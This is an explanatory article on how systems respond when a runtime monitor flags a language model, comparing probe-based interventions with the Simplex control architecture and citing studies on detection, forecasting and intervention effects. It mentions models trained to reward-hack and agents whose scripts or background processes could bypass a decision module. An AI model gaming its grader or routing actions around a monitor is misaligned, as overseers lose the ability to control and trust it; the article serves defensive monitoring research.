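# Designing interventions that act when a runtime monitor flags a language model

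## What happens when a monitor flags a language model

A runtime monitor scores a language model's output, or the internal state behind it, while the model is still generating. When the score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises a flag. The flag is a prediction about the continuation, which is what the model would write or do next if the system did nothing. The continuation might include an invented court case, a dangerous dose, or a command that wipes a disk. The intervention is whatever the system does in response to the flag. The system may delete the last few sentences and let the model try again, push the next words in a safer direction, decline to answer, or pass the request to another model or a person.

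The monitor and the intervention are separate components, and a good monitor can be paired with a poor intervention. The monitor's mistakes also limit what any intervention can achieve, so choosing an intervention starts with understanding how the monitor works.

### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far, including the user's question, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that the model therefore conditions on its own earlier output as well as on the prompt. Any mistake it writes becomes part of the input for every later token.

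The model turns the text into probabilities through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer adds information to that vector, some of it drawn from earlier tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe this process as a stream that every layer reads from and writes back into, in the same textbook's chapter on transformers, the standard design for these models. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and it has several thousand entries in the models that most monitoring studies use.

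A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights come from labelled examples. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had open models write long factual answers, then had a stronger model with web search check the names, dates and citations in them. Every token inside a fabricated item got the label 1 and every token inside a supported item got 0. Training adjusted w and b until the scores matched the labels as well as they could, and left the language model itself unchanged.

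Probes are popular because they need almost no extra computation. They read hidden states that the model has already computed, whereas having a second language model of similar ability check everything could double the cost of a service (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group's Sing Team (2026) found that probing increased the delay between tokens by less than 0.5%. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026), designed for harmful dialogue, may use only what the ongoing generation has already computed at each step, with no second run of the model. Google has put probes into production in Gemini, where a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard in place of further generation. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on users' prompts rather than on the model's answers, and got the best results by sending uncertain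 cases on to a language model.

A thousand-token answer yields a thousand scores, which some rule has to turn into one decision. The usual rule raises the flag at the first token whose score reaches the threshold. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) instead averages the scores over the model's whole stretch of reasoning and flags the answer if the average reaches 0.5. Averaging smooths out stray peaks, but it delays the decision until the reasoning ends and hides when the high scores occurred. In the paper's experiments on models trained to exploit flaws in how their answers were graded, the signal in a Llama model was strongest early and then faded, while in a Qwen model it grew towards the end.

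### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor's miss rate is the share of bad continuations it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless continuations it flags. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 answers.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad continuation | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless continuation | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The miss rate here is 30 out of 100, or 30%, and the false-alarm rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 70 out of 160, or about 44%. It falls as bad answers become rarer. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

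These rates are close to what good probes achieve. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on medical questions. With the threshold set so that the probe wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, it missed 35% of fabricated ones. A version that also trains small additions to the model's own layers missed 29%.

Those rates are per name, date or citation, and a long answer contains many of them. If an answer contains twenty genuine items and the errors are independent, a 10% false-alarm rate per item gives an 88% chance of at least one false flag. The errors won't be fully independent in practice, so this figure is approximate. A designer whose intervention stops the whole answer at any flag needs the false-alarm rate per answer, because using the per-item rate would greatly underestimate how often answers are stopped by false flags.

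Researchers often summarize the trade-off between the two errors with one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

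AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it is a poor guide to how well a monitor will perform at the threshold used in practice. The Sing Team's medical monitor has an AUROC of 0.85. In a held-out test, it missed 48% of the dangerous answers when its threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, and 88% when the limit was 1%.

AUROC also doesn't measure when a flag comes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) studies answers that collapse into a repeating loop and run until they hit the length limit. A rule that flags only the last permitted token gets an almost perfect AUROC on this failure, but it flags too late to prevent anything. The paper's probes showed a milder version of the same problem. On one model, AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read, but the probe flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop at the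 best layer as at the worst. The relevant measure for an intervention is lead time, the number of tokens or seconds between the flag and the harm it predicts.

### One flagged answer

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks a medical chatbot how to take methotrexate. Doctors prescribe the drug for this disease once a week, and the same dose taken daily can kill. The chatbot first explains correctly what the drug does, why the patient needs regular blood tests and why doctors add folic acid. Then it writes "take 15 mg once a". The next token should be "week", but the model gives "day" a higher probability.

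A check on the patient's question would have found nothing wrong, and a check on the finished answer would have come after the error. The Sing Team designed SingProbe-Med for errors of this kind. It computes four scores at every token. Eligibility measures whether the text is making a claim with clinical consequences. Global risk measures whether the answer as a whole is heading towards a harmful conclusion. Future risk estimates whether a recognisable error will appear within the next 32 tokens, and the error-boundary score marks the point where an error has just become recognisable. The controller acts only when eligibility is above its threshold. It also requires either high global risk, or moderate global risk together with a high score for future risk or error boundary.

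In the methotrexate answer, the passage on blood tests would leave global risk low. Future risk climbs as the answer reaches the dose, and with luck the rule is met at "once a", one token before the dosing error. The system can then respond in several ways.

- Backtrack: delete the text back to an earlier point, perhaps the start of the dosing sentence, and generate again from there.
- Resample: draw one or more fresh continuations from the same point and keep one that passes the check.
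- Steer: alter the model's hidden states or token probabilities for the next stretch, so that "week" overtakes "day". SingProbe-Med does this, marking down the tokens favoured by a copy of the model trained on dangerous medical answers.
- Abstain: stop, and tell the patient to ask a pharmacist about the dose.
- Hand over: pass the question, with or without the text so far, to a different model.
- Escalate: hold the answer while a slower automatic check or a person reviews it.

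What the patient sees depends on the intervention and on how the service delivers text. Many chatbots show each token as it arrives. If the flag comes one token late, the patient has already read "once a day", and the system can only repair the answer with a visible correction. A service can avoid this with a hold-back buffer of generated tokens that the user doesn't see until the monitor has scored them. With a thirty-token buffer, the system could replace the whole dosing sentence, and the patient would notice at most a short pause. Abstaining is visible either way, because the answer stops where the patient most needed it.

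### Text can wait, actions may not

The buffer works because text has no effect until someone reads it. A model that works as an agent also issues commands to other software to edit files, run programs, send e-mail or place orders. A command has no effect until the software executes it, so the system can hold it back as it does a sentence, and the only drawback is delay. After execution, some actions can be undone, such as an edit to a file under version control, but others cannot, such as sending an e-mail that its recipient has read.

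Some interventions that work for text are hazardous after a model has taken an action. Backtracking over a payment removes it from the model's context but doesn't reverse it, so the model may well pay again. Stopping is also risky, because an agent that halts after deleting old records but before writing new ones leaves things worse than if it had finished or never started. The monitor therefore has to flag an agent's action before the action is executed, and the designer has to know which commands are reversible.

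### What a flag leaves undecided

The Sing Team's results show that a system can detect most wrong answers and still correct few of them. The team compared the medical model's answers with and without the intervention, and reported changes both across the whole test set and among the answers where the system had acted. Assuming that an answer stays the same when the system does not act, the ratio between these two sets of figures implies that it acted on about 83% of the wrong answers and 27% of the safe ones, a looser setting than the 10% limit above. Of every 100 wrong answers, steering made about 13 safe and another 12 uncertain. The other 75 stayed wrong, although the system had intervened in 58 of them. Steering also spoiled about two of every 100 safe answers.

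If the system had stopped at each of those same flags, it would have blocked about 83 of the 100 wrong answers, along with 27 of the 100 safe ones. The monitor is the same in both cases. Which outcome is better depends on how harmful a wrong dose is compared with no answer, which AUROC does not measure.

Obeso and colleagues tested stopping on short factual questions. When any token's score crossed the threshold, their system stopped answering and printed that it did not know. Without the monitor, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping at flags made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing fabrication meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which the researchers judged too great a loss for real use.

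Interventions differ in delay as much as in accuracy. The Sing Team's medical model took an average of 37 seconds to complete a request. Steering needs a second copy of the model, and running that copy throughout every answer raised the average to 61 seconds. Running it for only 64 tokens after a flag would lower the average to an estimated 39 seconds. A second opinion from a pharmacist could take an hour, which might be acceptable for a patient but would be too slow for a trading program. The intervention can also fail outright, since another model may make the same mistake about methotrexate.

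Engineers who build aircraft and industrial controllers have long faced a similar choice. One of their answers is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches from a capable but unverified controller to a simpler one they trust.

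## When a Simplex system switches to its fallback

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could replace control software while the machine was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories and defence systems that kept outdated programs because a faulty update could halt the whole operation. The researchers demonstrated Simplex with a computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples without constant correction. Audience members could rewrite the control program as it ran and insert any bug they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

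*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. An engineer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one that nobody has managed to verify. The system runs the fast program first but allows it only to rearrange items, not to add, delete or alter them. The system then runs a short check of whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the slow program sets a limit on the delay.

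A check like this is impossible for most machines, because nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check where the command leads. The system rejects commands that might take the machine beyond the point where the simple controller could stabilise it, and executes all others, even if they are bad. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

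### The recoverable region and the switching rule

A Simplex system has two controllers. The advanced controller normally runs the machine and may be too complex to verify. The baseline controller is the fallback and has been proven to keep the machine safe. A decision module checks the machine's state at fixed intervals and determines which controller's commands take effect.

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) defines a state as recoverable if the baseline controller, which is the fallback, could take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. The recoverable region is the set of these states. The definition has no time limit because nobody knows in general how long the fallback will need to overcome the machine's momentum.

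A state can be safe without being recoverable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A decision module that waited for an unsafe state would therefore act too late. So would one that waited for the car to leave the recoverable region, since the baseline controller can no longer help there. The switching rule has to look one decision period ahead:

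Switch if one more decision period under the advanced controller could reach an unsafe state, or could end outside the recoverable region.

In symbols, let x be the current state, u the advanced controller's command and Δt the decision period. Let P(x, u) be every state the machine could pass through during the period, and E(x, u) every state it could be in at the end. With U for the unsafe states and G for the recoverable region, the advanced controller keeps control only while

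P(x, u) ∩ U = ∅ and E(x, u) ⊆ G.

The safety proof is an induction over decision periods. The machine starts in G. If both conditions hold at a check, the machine stays out of U until the next check, when it is in G again. If either condition fails, the machine is still in G, so the baseline controller takes over from a state it can manage. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, which could come from a neural network or a person.

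These sets are hard to compute. Yang and colleagues find G in advance with a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is positive at every unsafe state and at most zero at every starting state. The function never increases while the baseline controller is running, so the machine can't go from a starting state to an unsafe one. For P and E, the decision module computes during operation which states the machine could reach in one period. These computations usually overestimate the reachable states, which preserves safety but causes unnecessary switches.

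### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s. The decision module checks the car every 0.5 seconds, and between checks the advanced controller may accelerate it at up to 2 m/s². The baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops.

In the worst case, the car accelerates for the whole of the next half second. It covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 m. The decision module must therefore switch when the gap falls below 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m. For speed v, maximum acceleration a and braking b, the switching distance is

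D = vΔt + ½aΔt² + (v + aΔt)² / 2b.

At 20 m/s the car can stop in 40 m, so the recoverable region includes every gap of at least 40 m. The other 14.35 m of the switching distance allow for what the advanced controller might do before the next check. The table shows how the switching distance depends on the design.

| Change to the example | Switch when the gap falls below |
|---|---|
| None | 54.35 m |
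| Brakes of 8 m/s² | 37.8 m |
| A check every second | 69.4 m |
| The module knows the next command is to coast | 50 m |
| Wet road, brakes of 4 m/s² | 65.4 m |

A stronger fallback lets a Simplex system switch later, so the advanced controller can stay in control longer. Similarly, how early a language model's monitor must flag a problem depends on which intervention follows.

If the decision module doesn't account for the wet road, it will let the car continue at a gap of 54.35 m, and in the worst case the car will hit the wall at about 9 m/s with its brakes fully on. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn of this type of failure in *RSimplex*. Simplex copes with faults in the advanced controller's software, but a physical fault can change how the machine responds and invalidate the original design.

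### Checking the fallback's plan at runtime

Verifying a baseline controller in advance is often impractical. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that doesn't require it.

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller, which may itself be a neural network, writes a plan that begins with that command and ends in a condition the machine can remain in indefinitely, such as a standstill.
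3. The decision module simulates the plan. If every resulting state is safe, it executes the first command and stores the rest.
4. If the plan fails the check or arrives too late, the module discards it and executes the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

In the car example, suppose the gap is 60 m and the advanced controller proposes to accelerate. The baseline controller adds "then brake until stopped". The whole plan needs 54.35 m, so the module accepts it. Half a second later, the gap is 49.75 m and the speed is 21 m/s. Accelerating for another half second and then braking would need 59.15 m, so the module rejects the new plan and follows the stored one, which needs 44.1 m. The car would stop just as safely if the baseline controller had crashed or produced nonsense at that moment.

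The safety theorem requires the decision module to accept only plans that are safe indefinitely, to have such a plan when the system starts, and to have an accurate model of the machine, including outside disturbances. The proof of safety now depends on the decision module and its model instead of the baseline controller.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will be useful, because a module that rejected every new plan would satisfy it. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps full control. Each of its commands must leave the system able to stay safe, the baseline controller must always find a safe plan beginning with that command, and the module must accept every safe plan.

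In one application of the design, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks alone caused a collision. With the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern resembling a roundabout.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex runs either the advanced controller or the fallback, so near the boundary a tiny change in the state can switch the car from full acceleration to full braking. If the advanced controller regains control as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch back and forth rapidly, which is called chattering. Hobbs and colleagues note that chattering can wear out the machinery and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to keep the fallback running until a separate release condition holds. The later section on handovers covers how to return control.

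Another remedy is a filter that changes the advanced controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. If the controller asks for u_des, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_des‖²

subject to constraints that keep the state inside a safe region. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. Its output varies smoothly, which removes the chattering, but it needs more computation and has to know how the safety constraints respond to small changes in the command.

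Suppose the car is 52 m from the wall and the advanced controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². A Simplex system would brake at 5 m/s². A filter would apply the largest acceleration that still leaves room to stop after the next half second, about 0.9 m/s², so the car would still speed up, but more gradually. At 45 m the filter would brake at about 2.4 m/s². It would apply the full 5 m/s² only at 40 m, the edge of the recoverable region.

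This approach depends on a useful measure of distance between commands, which exists for accelerations but not for text. "Once a day" and "once a week" differ by a single word, and two delete commands that differ by one character can remove different directories. A model's hidden states are vectors, so distances between them are easy to compute. Steering, which modifies these states, is therefore the intervention most like a safety filter, although a small change in a hidden state may still have a large effect on meaning.

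### Auto GCAS, a system that takes control from pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies runtime assurance to fighter aircraft, with the human pilot as the advanced controller. It continuously predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

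Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the cockpit's spoken altitude warning, the pull-up command that followed, or the instructor's three radio calls to recover. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

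*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) credits Auto GCAS with saving twelve F-16s and three F-22s. These counts are strong evidence that the system works, but they leave out false activations and crashes it failed to prevent. The US armed forces are still extending its use, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft.

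The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre or turn the whole system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it puts the system's purpose, preventing collisions, last.

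The designers used a 1995 experiment to decide how late the system should act. Pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from this that an activation would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Acting so late keeps false alarms rare, but it works only because the escape manoeuvre is fast and its path is predictable.

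One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The medical probe from Obeso and colleagues, set to flag 10% of genuine items, would be far too unreliable for this role. False alarms matter less when an unnecessary intervention does little harm. Hobbs and colleagues mention lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way.

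### Four conditions for using Simplex with language models

Researchers have begun to propose similar structures for language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, with a verified controller ready to take over. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) extends the idea to conversation, which it treats as a path through permitted and forbidden states. A second model checks each proposed reply, and the system can block it, generate another or redirect the conversation.

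The Simplex proof applies to such a system only under four conditions. The system must be able to measure the state that safety depends on, and the designer must know the recoverable region. The fallback must be verified, or at least produce plans that the system can check. Every output must pass through the decision module before it takes effect.

Measuring the state is harder for a language model than for a car. The software can read every token and hidden state exactly, but safety depends on facts outside the model, such as whether a dose is correct, and a probe only estimates those. Simplex can tolerate measurement error with a known limit because the decision module can plan for every state within that limit. A probe's error has no known limit, and its score for a fabricated citation may be as low as for a genuine one.

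An agent's surroundings are easier to measure, since ordinary software can check whether a backup exists or a payment has gone through. Zheng and colleagues propose that the system translate what it perceives into an explicit description of objects and their relations, and report "unknown" when it is too uncertain. The decision module can then check this description, though it can still be wrong. People's states of mind are much harder to describe. Ramnauth and colleagues tested their system in autism therapy and for calming situations at schools. They say it offers no absolute formal guarantees, because its estimates of the state are uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into precise rules.

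All text in a hold-back buffer is in the recoverable region, because deleting it before the user sees it restores the earlier state exactly. Cars have no equivalent fallback, but this one works only until the user has read the text.

For an agent, the region depends on which actions the system can undo. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi suggest measuring the safety margin of a system that moves in distinct steps by counting the hazardous states it must pass through before harm occurs. An agent that deletes a database's backup has not lost any data yet, but it would if it then deleted the original. A designer could forbid the agent to delete a backup whenever it has permission to delete the original.

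Looking one decision period ahead is also harder with an agent. The car can move at most 10.25 m before the next check, whereas an agent's next command could be anything its permissions allow. If the decision module had to allow for the worst possible command, it would switch at almost every step. It must therefore receive the actual command before execution, just as knowing that the car would coast shortened the switching distance. The module must then predict the command's effects, which is easy for renaming a file but can be very hard for a script the agent has just written. The designer can run the script in an isolated copy of the system or save a snapshot first, but neither precaution can recall an e-mail that has already been sent.

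A fallback that always prints the same refusal is easy to verify, but it may not leave the user safe. If an answer about methotrexate stops before the dose, the patient may guess and take the drug daily. A Simplex fallback has to leave the system in a state where it can safely remain. A car can stop, but an aeroplane in flight may have to circle instead. An agent's fallback might be to lose permission to change anything but still be able to read files and report what it left unfinished.

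A second language model can give a more helpful answer than a refusal, but it isn't a verified fallback. Zheng and colleagues point out that formal verification scales badly to large language models. Black-Box Simplex partly solves this by requiring a reliable check on each plan instead of a proof about the model that wrote it. This works where checking a plan is easier than producing one, as in Sha's sorting example. A short program could compare "once a day" with a table of permitted dosing intervals, whichever model wrote the sentence. No comparable program can decide whether a paragraph of advice to a distressed person is safe.

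Closing every route around the decision module is mostly an engineering problem. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi required all communication between an untrusted program and the rest of the system to pass through the safety unit. They also considered giving that unit priority on the processor so that a runaway program could not delay it. A chatbot meets this requirement if its text reaches the user only after the monitor has checked it. An agent needs further safeguards because one approved script can issue hundreds of commands, and a background process may keep running after the system has stopped the agent. The designer also has to use the operating system's permissions to restrict what these scripts and processes can do.

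A coding agent can nearly meet all four conditions if it works on a disposable copy of a project without network access. Software can inspect the files, restoring a snapshot undoes any change, and nothing leaves the copy until a separate check approves it. That check is the remaining weakness, because code can pass tests and still be unsafe to use. A medical chatbot can meet the condition on routes by buffering its answers, but it has no reliable way to measure whether its advice is correct.

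Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) present *ADMITBench*, a benchmark that evaluates actions language models recommend to operators of industrial plants. Like Simplex, it separates the model that proposes an action from the component that judges it, but they state that it does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified runtime-assurance system. It treats holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. An action that fails any mandatory check is ineligible, however well it scores on the others.

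## Checking what a flag predicts

A Simplex decision module calculates whether the next command could take the machine out of the recoverable region. A language model's monitor only produces a score, and what a high score means depends on the examples its builders trained and tested it on. A flag can mean three different things.

- Presence: the text or the model's internal state already contains something bad.
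- Forecast: the continuation will probably turn out bad.
- Effect: intervening would lead to a better outcome than doing nothing.

If a chatbot writes "take 15 mg once a day" when the correct word is "week", a monitor can detect the error once "day" appears. At "once a", the error hasn't happened yet, so a useful flag has to predict it. Whether steering at that point would make the chatbot write "week" is a separate question, because steering can fail even when the prediction is right.

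For a prefix x, which is the text so far, the forecast is the probability V(x) that the continuation will be bad if nobody intervenes. The effect is

E(x) = V(x) − P(bad outcome | x, intervention).

A high V(x) leaves room for improvement, but E(x) can still be zero or negative.

What a score means depends on the labels used in training. Wilhelm and colleagues trained their reward-hacking classifier to distinguish the hidden states of a model fine-tuned to cheat from those of one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The classifier estimates which of the two models a hidden state came from, although they call its output a probability of reward hacking. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the answer involves reward hacking.

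In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to forecast whether a partial answer will turn out harmful. They cut answers off at many points and had four models each write four continuations from each cut. A safety model scored the sixteen results, and the average became the label for that partial answer. An opening such as "The" therefore gets a low label even if the original answer turned out harmful, because most answers that begin this way are harmless.

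Their largest monitor flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers by the end of the first unsafe sentence. A comparable monitor, trained to find the point where text has already become unsafe, flagged 89.9%. This is weak evidence of forecasting, because the first sentence was unsafe in 91% of the answers.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested whether a probe that detects errors also predicts their consequences. A program generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and 900 corrupted versions in which an earlier step had the wrong result. A corrupted problem might state that 12 boxes of 8 pens contain 97 pens, then ask how many remain after 20 are sold. A model that uses the stated total will answer 77, and one that recalculates it will answer 76.

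There were five kinds of error: adding one to the correct result, using the wrong operation, confusing units, multiplying by ten, and swapping a percentage for its complement, such as 80% for 20%. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish corrupted problems from clean ones in five model variants. Then, using only the corrupted problems, they measured whether the same probe gave higher scores when the error had changed the final answer from right to wrong.

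| Model | AUROC for detecting the error | AUROC for predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The probe detected errors almost perfectly but predicted the model's failures no better than guessing. Every corrupted problem contains an error, so the probe scores nearly all of them highly, whether or not the model recovers. In Qwen3-4B, for example, extended reasoning left detection unchanged, but accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%.

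The detection result is solid. When Goel and colleagues tested the probe on new problems, AUROC changed by at most 0.003. When they trained it on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, AUROC stayed above 0.91.

The failure result is less certain. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, so few answers could change from right to wrong. The paper's formula also counts an answer as a non-failure if it was wrong both with and without the injected error. The probe was trained only on labels for whether an error was present, so a probe trained on final outcomes might predict failure better.

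### Rescued and broken answers

The researchers next used the probe to trigger three interventions, with a limit of three triggers per problem.

- Reprompt: add an instruction to recheck the work.
- Replace the earlier step: have the model write the previous step again, then continue from the new version.
- Branch and pick: sample several versions of the current step and keep the one with the lowest probe score.

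They counted wrong answers that became right and right answers that became wrong. These are the results for 65 corrupted problems on Qwen2.5-3B:

| Intervention | Rescued | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the earlier step | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Branch and pick | 4 | 1 | 3 |

According to the paper's abstract, reprompting breaks about as many answers as it rescues, but on this model it changed none. On Llama-3.1-8B, branch and pick rescued four answers and broke none.

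These samples are too small to rank the interventions. If each changed answer were equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least as favourable as 21 to 16 would occur about a quarter of the time. A split at least as favourable as 4 to 1 would occur 19% of the time, and 4 to 0 would occur 6% of the time. Results also varied with the kind of error. Among 16 unit errors, replacing the earlier step rescued seven answers and broke one. Among 11 percentage errors, it rescued two and broke four.

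Replacing the earlier step also reduced the share of corrupted problems that the probe flagged, from 96–100% to 32–39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. A designer who judged this intervention by the monitor's score would have considered it very successful, so the final answers have to be checked separately.

### Forecasting harm from a safe prefix

The Sing Team tested forecasting more directly in *SingProbe Technical Report*. It collected 500 questions, each with the beginning of an answer that was still safe. The answer later became unsafe in 350 cases and stayed safe in 150. The team recorded the monitor's score at the last token of each beginning, then had the model generate eight continuations from that point.

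The share of unsafe continuations rose with the score, from about 2% in the lowest band to 43% in the highest, compared with 12% overall. Every prefix was safe, so the monitor could not have been detecting harm already in the answer. This is evidence that its scores forecast unsafe continuations, whereas the arithmetic study did not find evidence of forecasting. The team also used the scores to discard risky continuations, an approach covered in the section on backtracking.

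Even in the highest band, 57% of the continuations were safe, so a system that stopped every answer there would stop more safe answers than unsafe ones.

Another language model labelled the continuations, and the Sing Team acknowledges that these labels may not be the ground truth. If that model and the monitor both overreact to the same sensitive topics, their agreement will make the forecast look more accurate than it is. People would need to check a sample of the labels, especially those in the highest band.

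The question itself may also explain part of the result, because a harmful question makes an unsafe continuation more likely however the answer begins. The test doesn't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the answer's opening. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a monitor that predicts harm from the hidden states after the first token. Some of the monitor's false alarms came from sensitive questions that the model went on to answer safely.

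### Whether intervening changes the outcome

A good forecast can still lead to a harmful intervention. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether its task would fail, using the tasks' final outcomes as labels. The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it put the probability of failure above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning.

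On multi-step research questions, these interventions reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to at most 38.5%. In one comparison, a second agent, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded on 57% of tasks without intervention, 51% with it, and 49% when the system intervened equally often but at random moments. Accurate timing made little difference because the interruption itself caused most of the drop in success.

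Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with a simple calculation. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it breaks. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only when p > d / (r + d). In a 50-task pilot in a simulated household, p was about 89%, r 12% and d 56%. Intervention helps there only if more than 82% of tasks would otherwise fail, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The best variant gained 2.8 points in the full test of 202 tasks. The pilot's estimate of d was rough, since a run of 50 tasks with an 11% success rate contains only five or six successes that could be broken.

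Better prediction would have helped only a little. The researchers estimated that intervening only on tasks that were going to fail would have raised success on the research questions by 4 to 8 points.

Medical triage shows a similar gap between detecting a problem and correcting it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave a model 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. A probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers identified only 45% of the hazards, or 73% on a less strict reading. The most successful correction, which altered the model's hidden states, fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had previously identified.

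At a lower strength, the same method fixed five answers and broke five, while a change in a random direction fixed seven and broke seven. Any disturbance can change some answers, so an experiment that measures an intervention's effect needs a random change as a control. In the *ForeSight* experiments, moving hidden states away from the direction associated with harm lowered the share of harmful answers from 79% to 70%. A random change lowered the share to 74%, which accounts for about half of the apparent benefit.

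Such comparisons are unusually easy with language models because a researcher can save a prefix and generate many continuations from it, some with the intervention and some without. For an agent, the researcher must also reset the environment to the same state before each run, which is possible in testing but rarely in a live service.

### Most flags are false when harm is rare

Suppose one continuation in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has a 10% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Among a million continuations, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 8% (90 of 1,090 flags).

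In general, if π is the share of continuations that are bad, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate,

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

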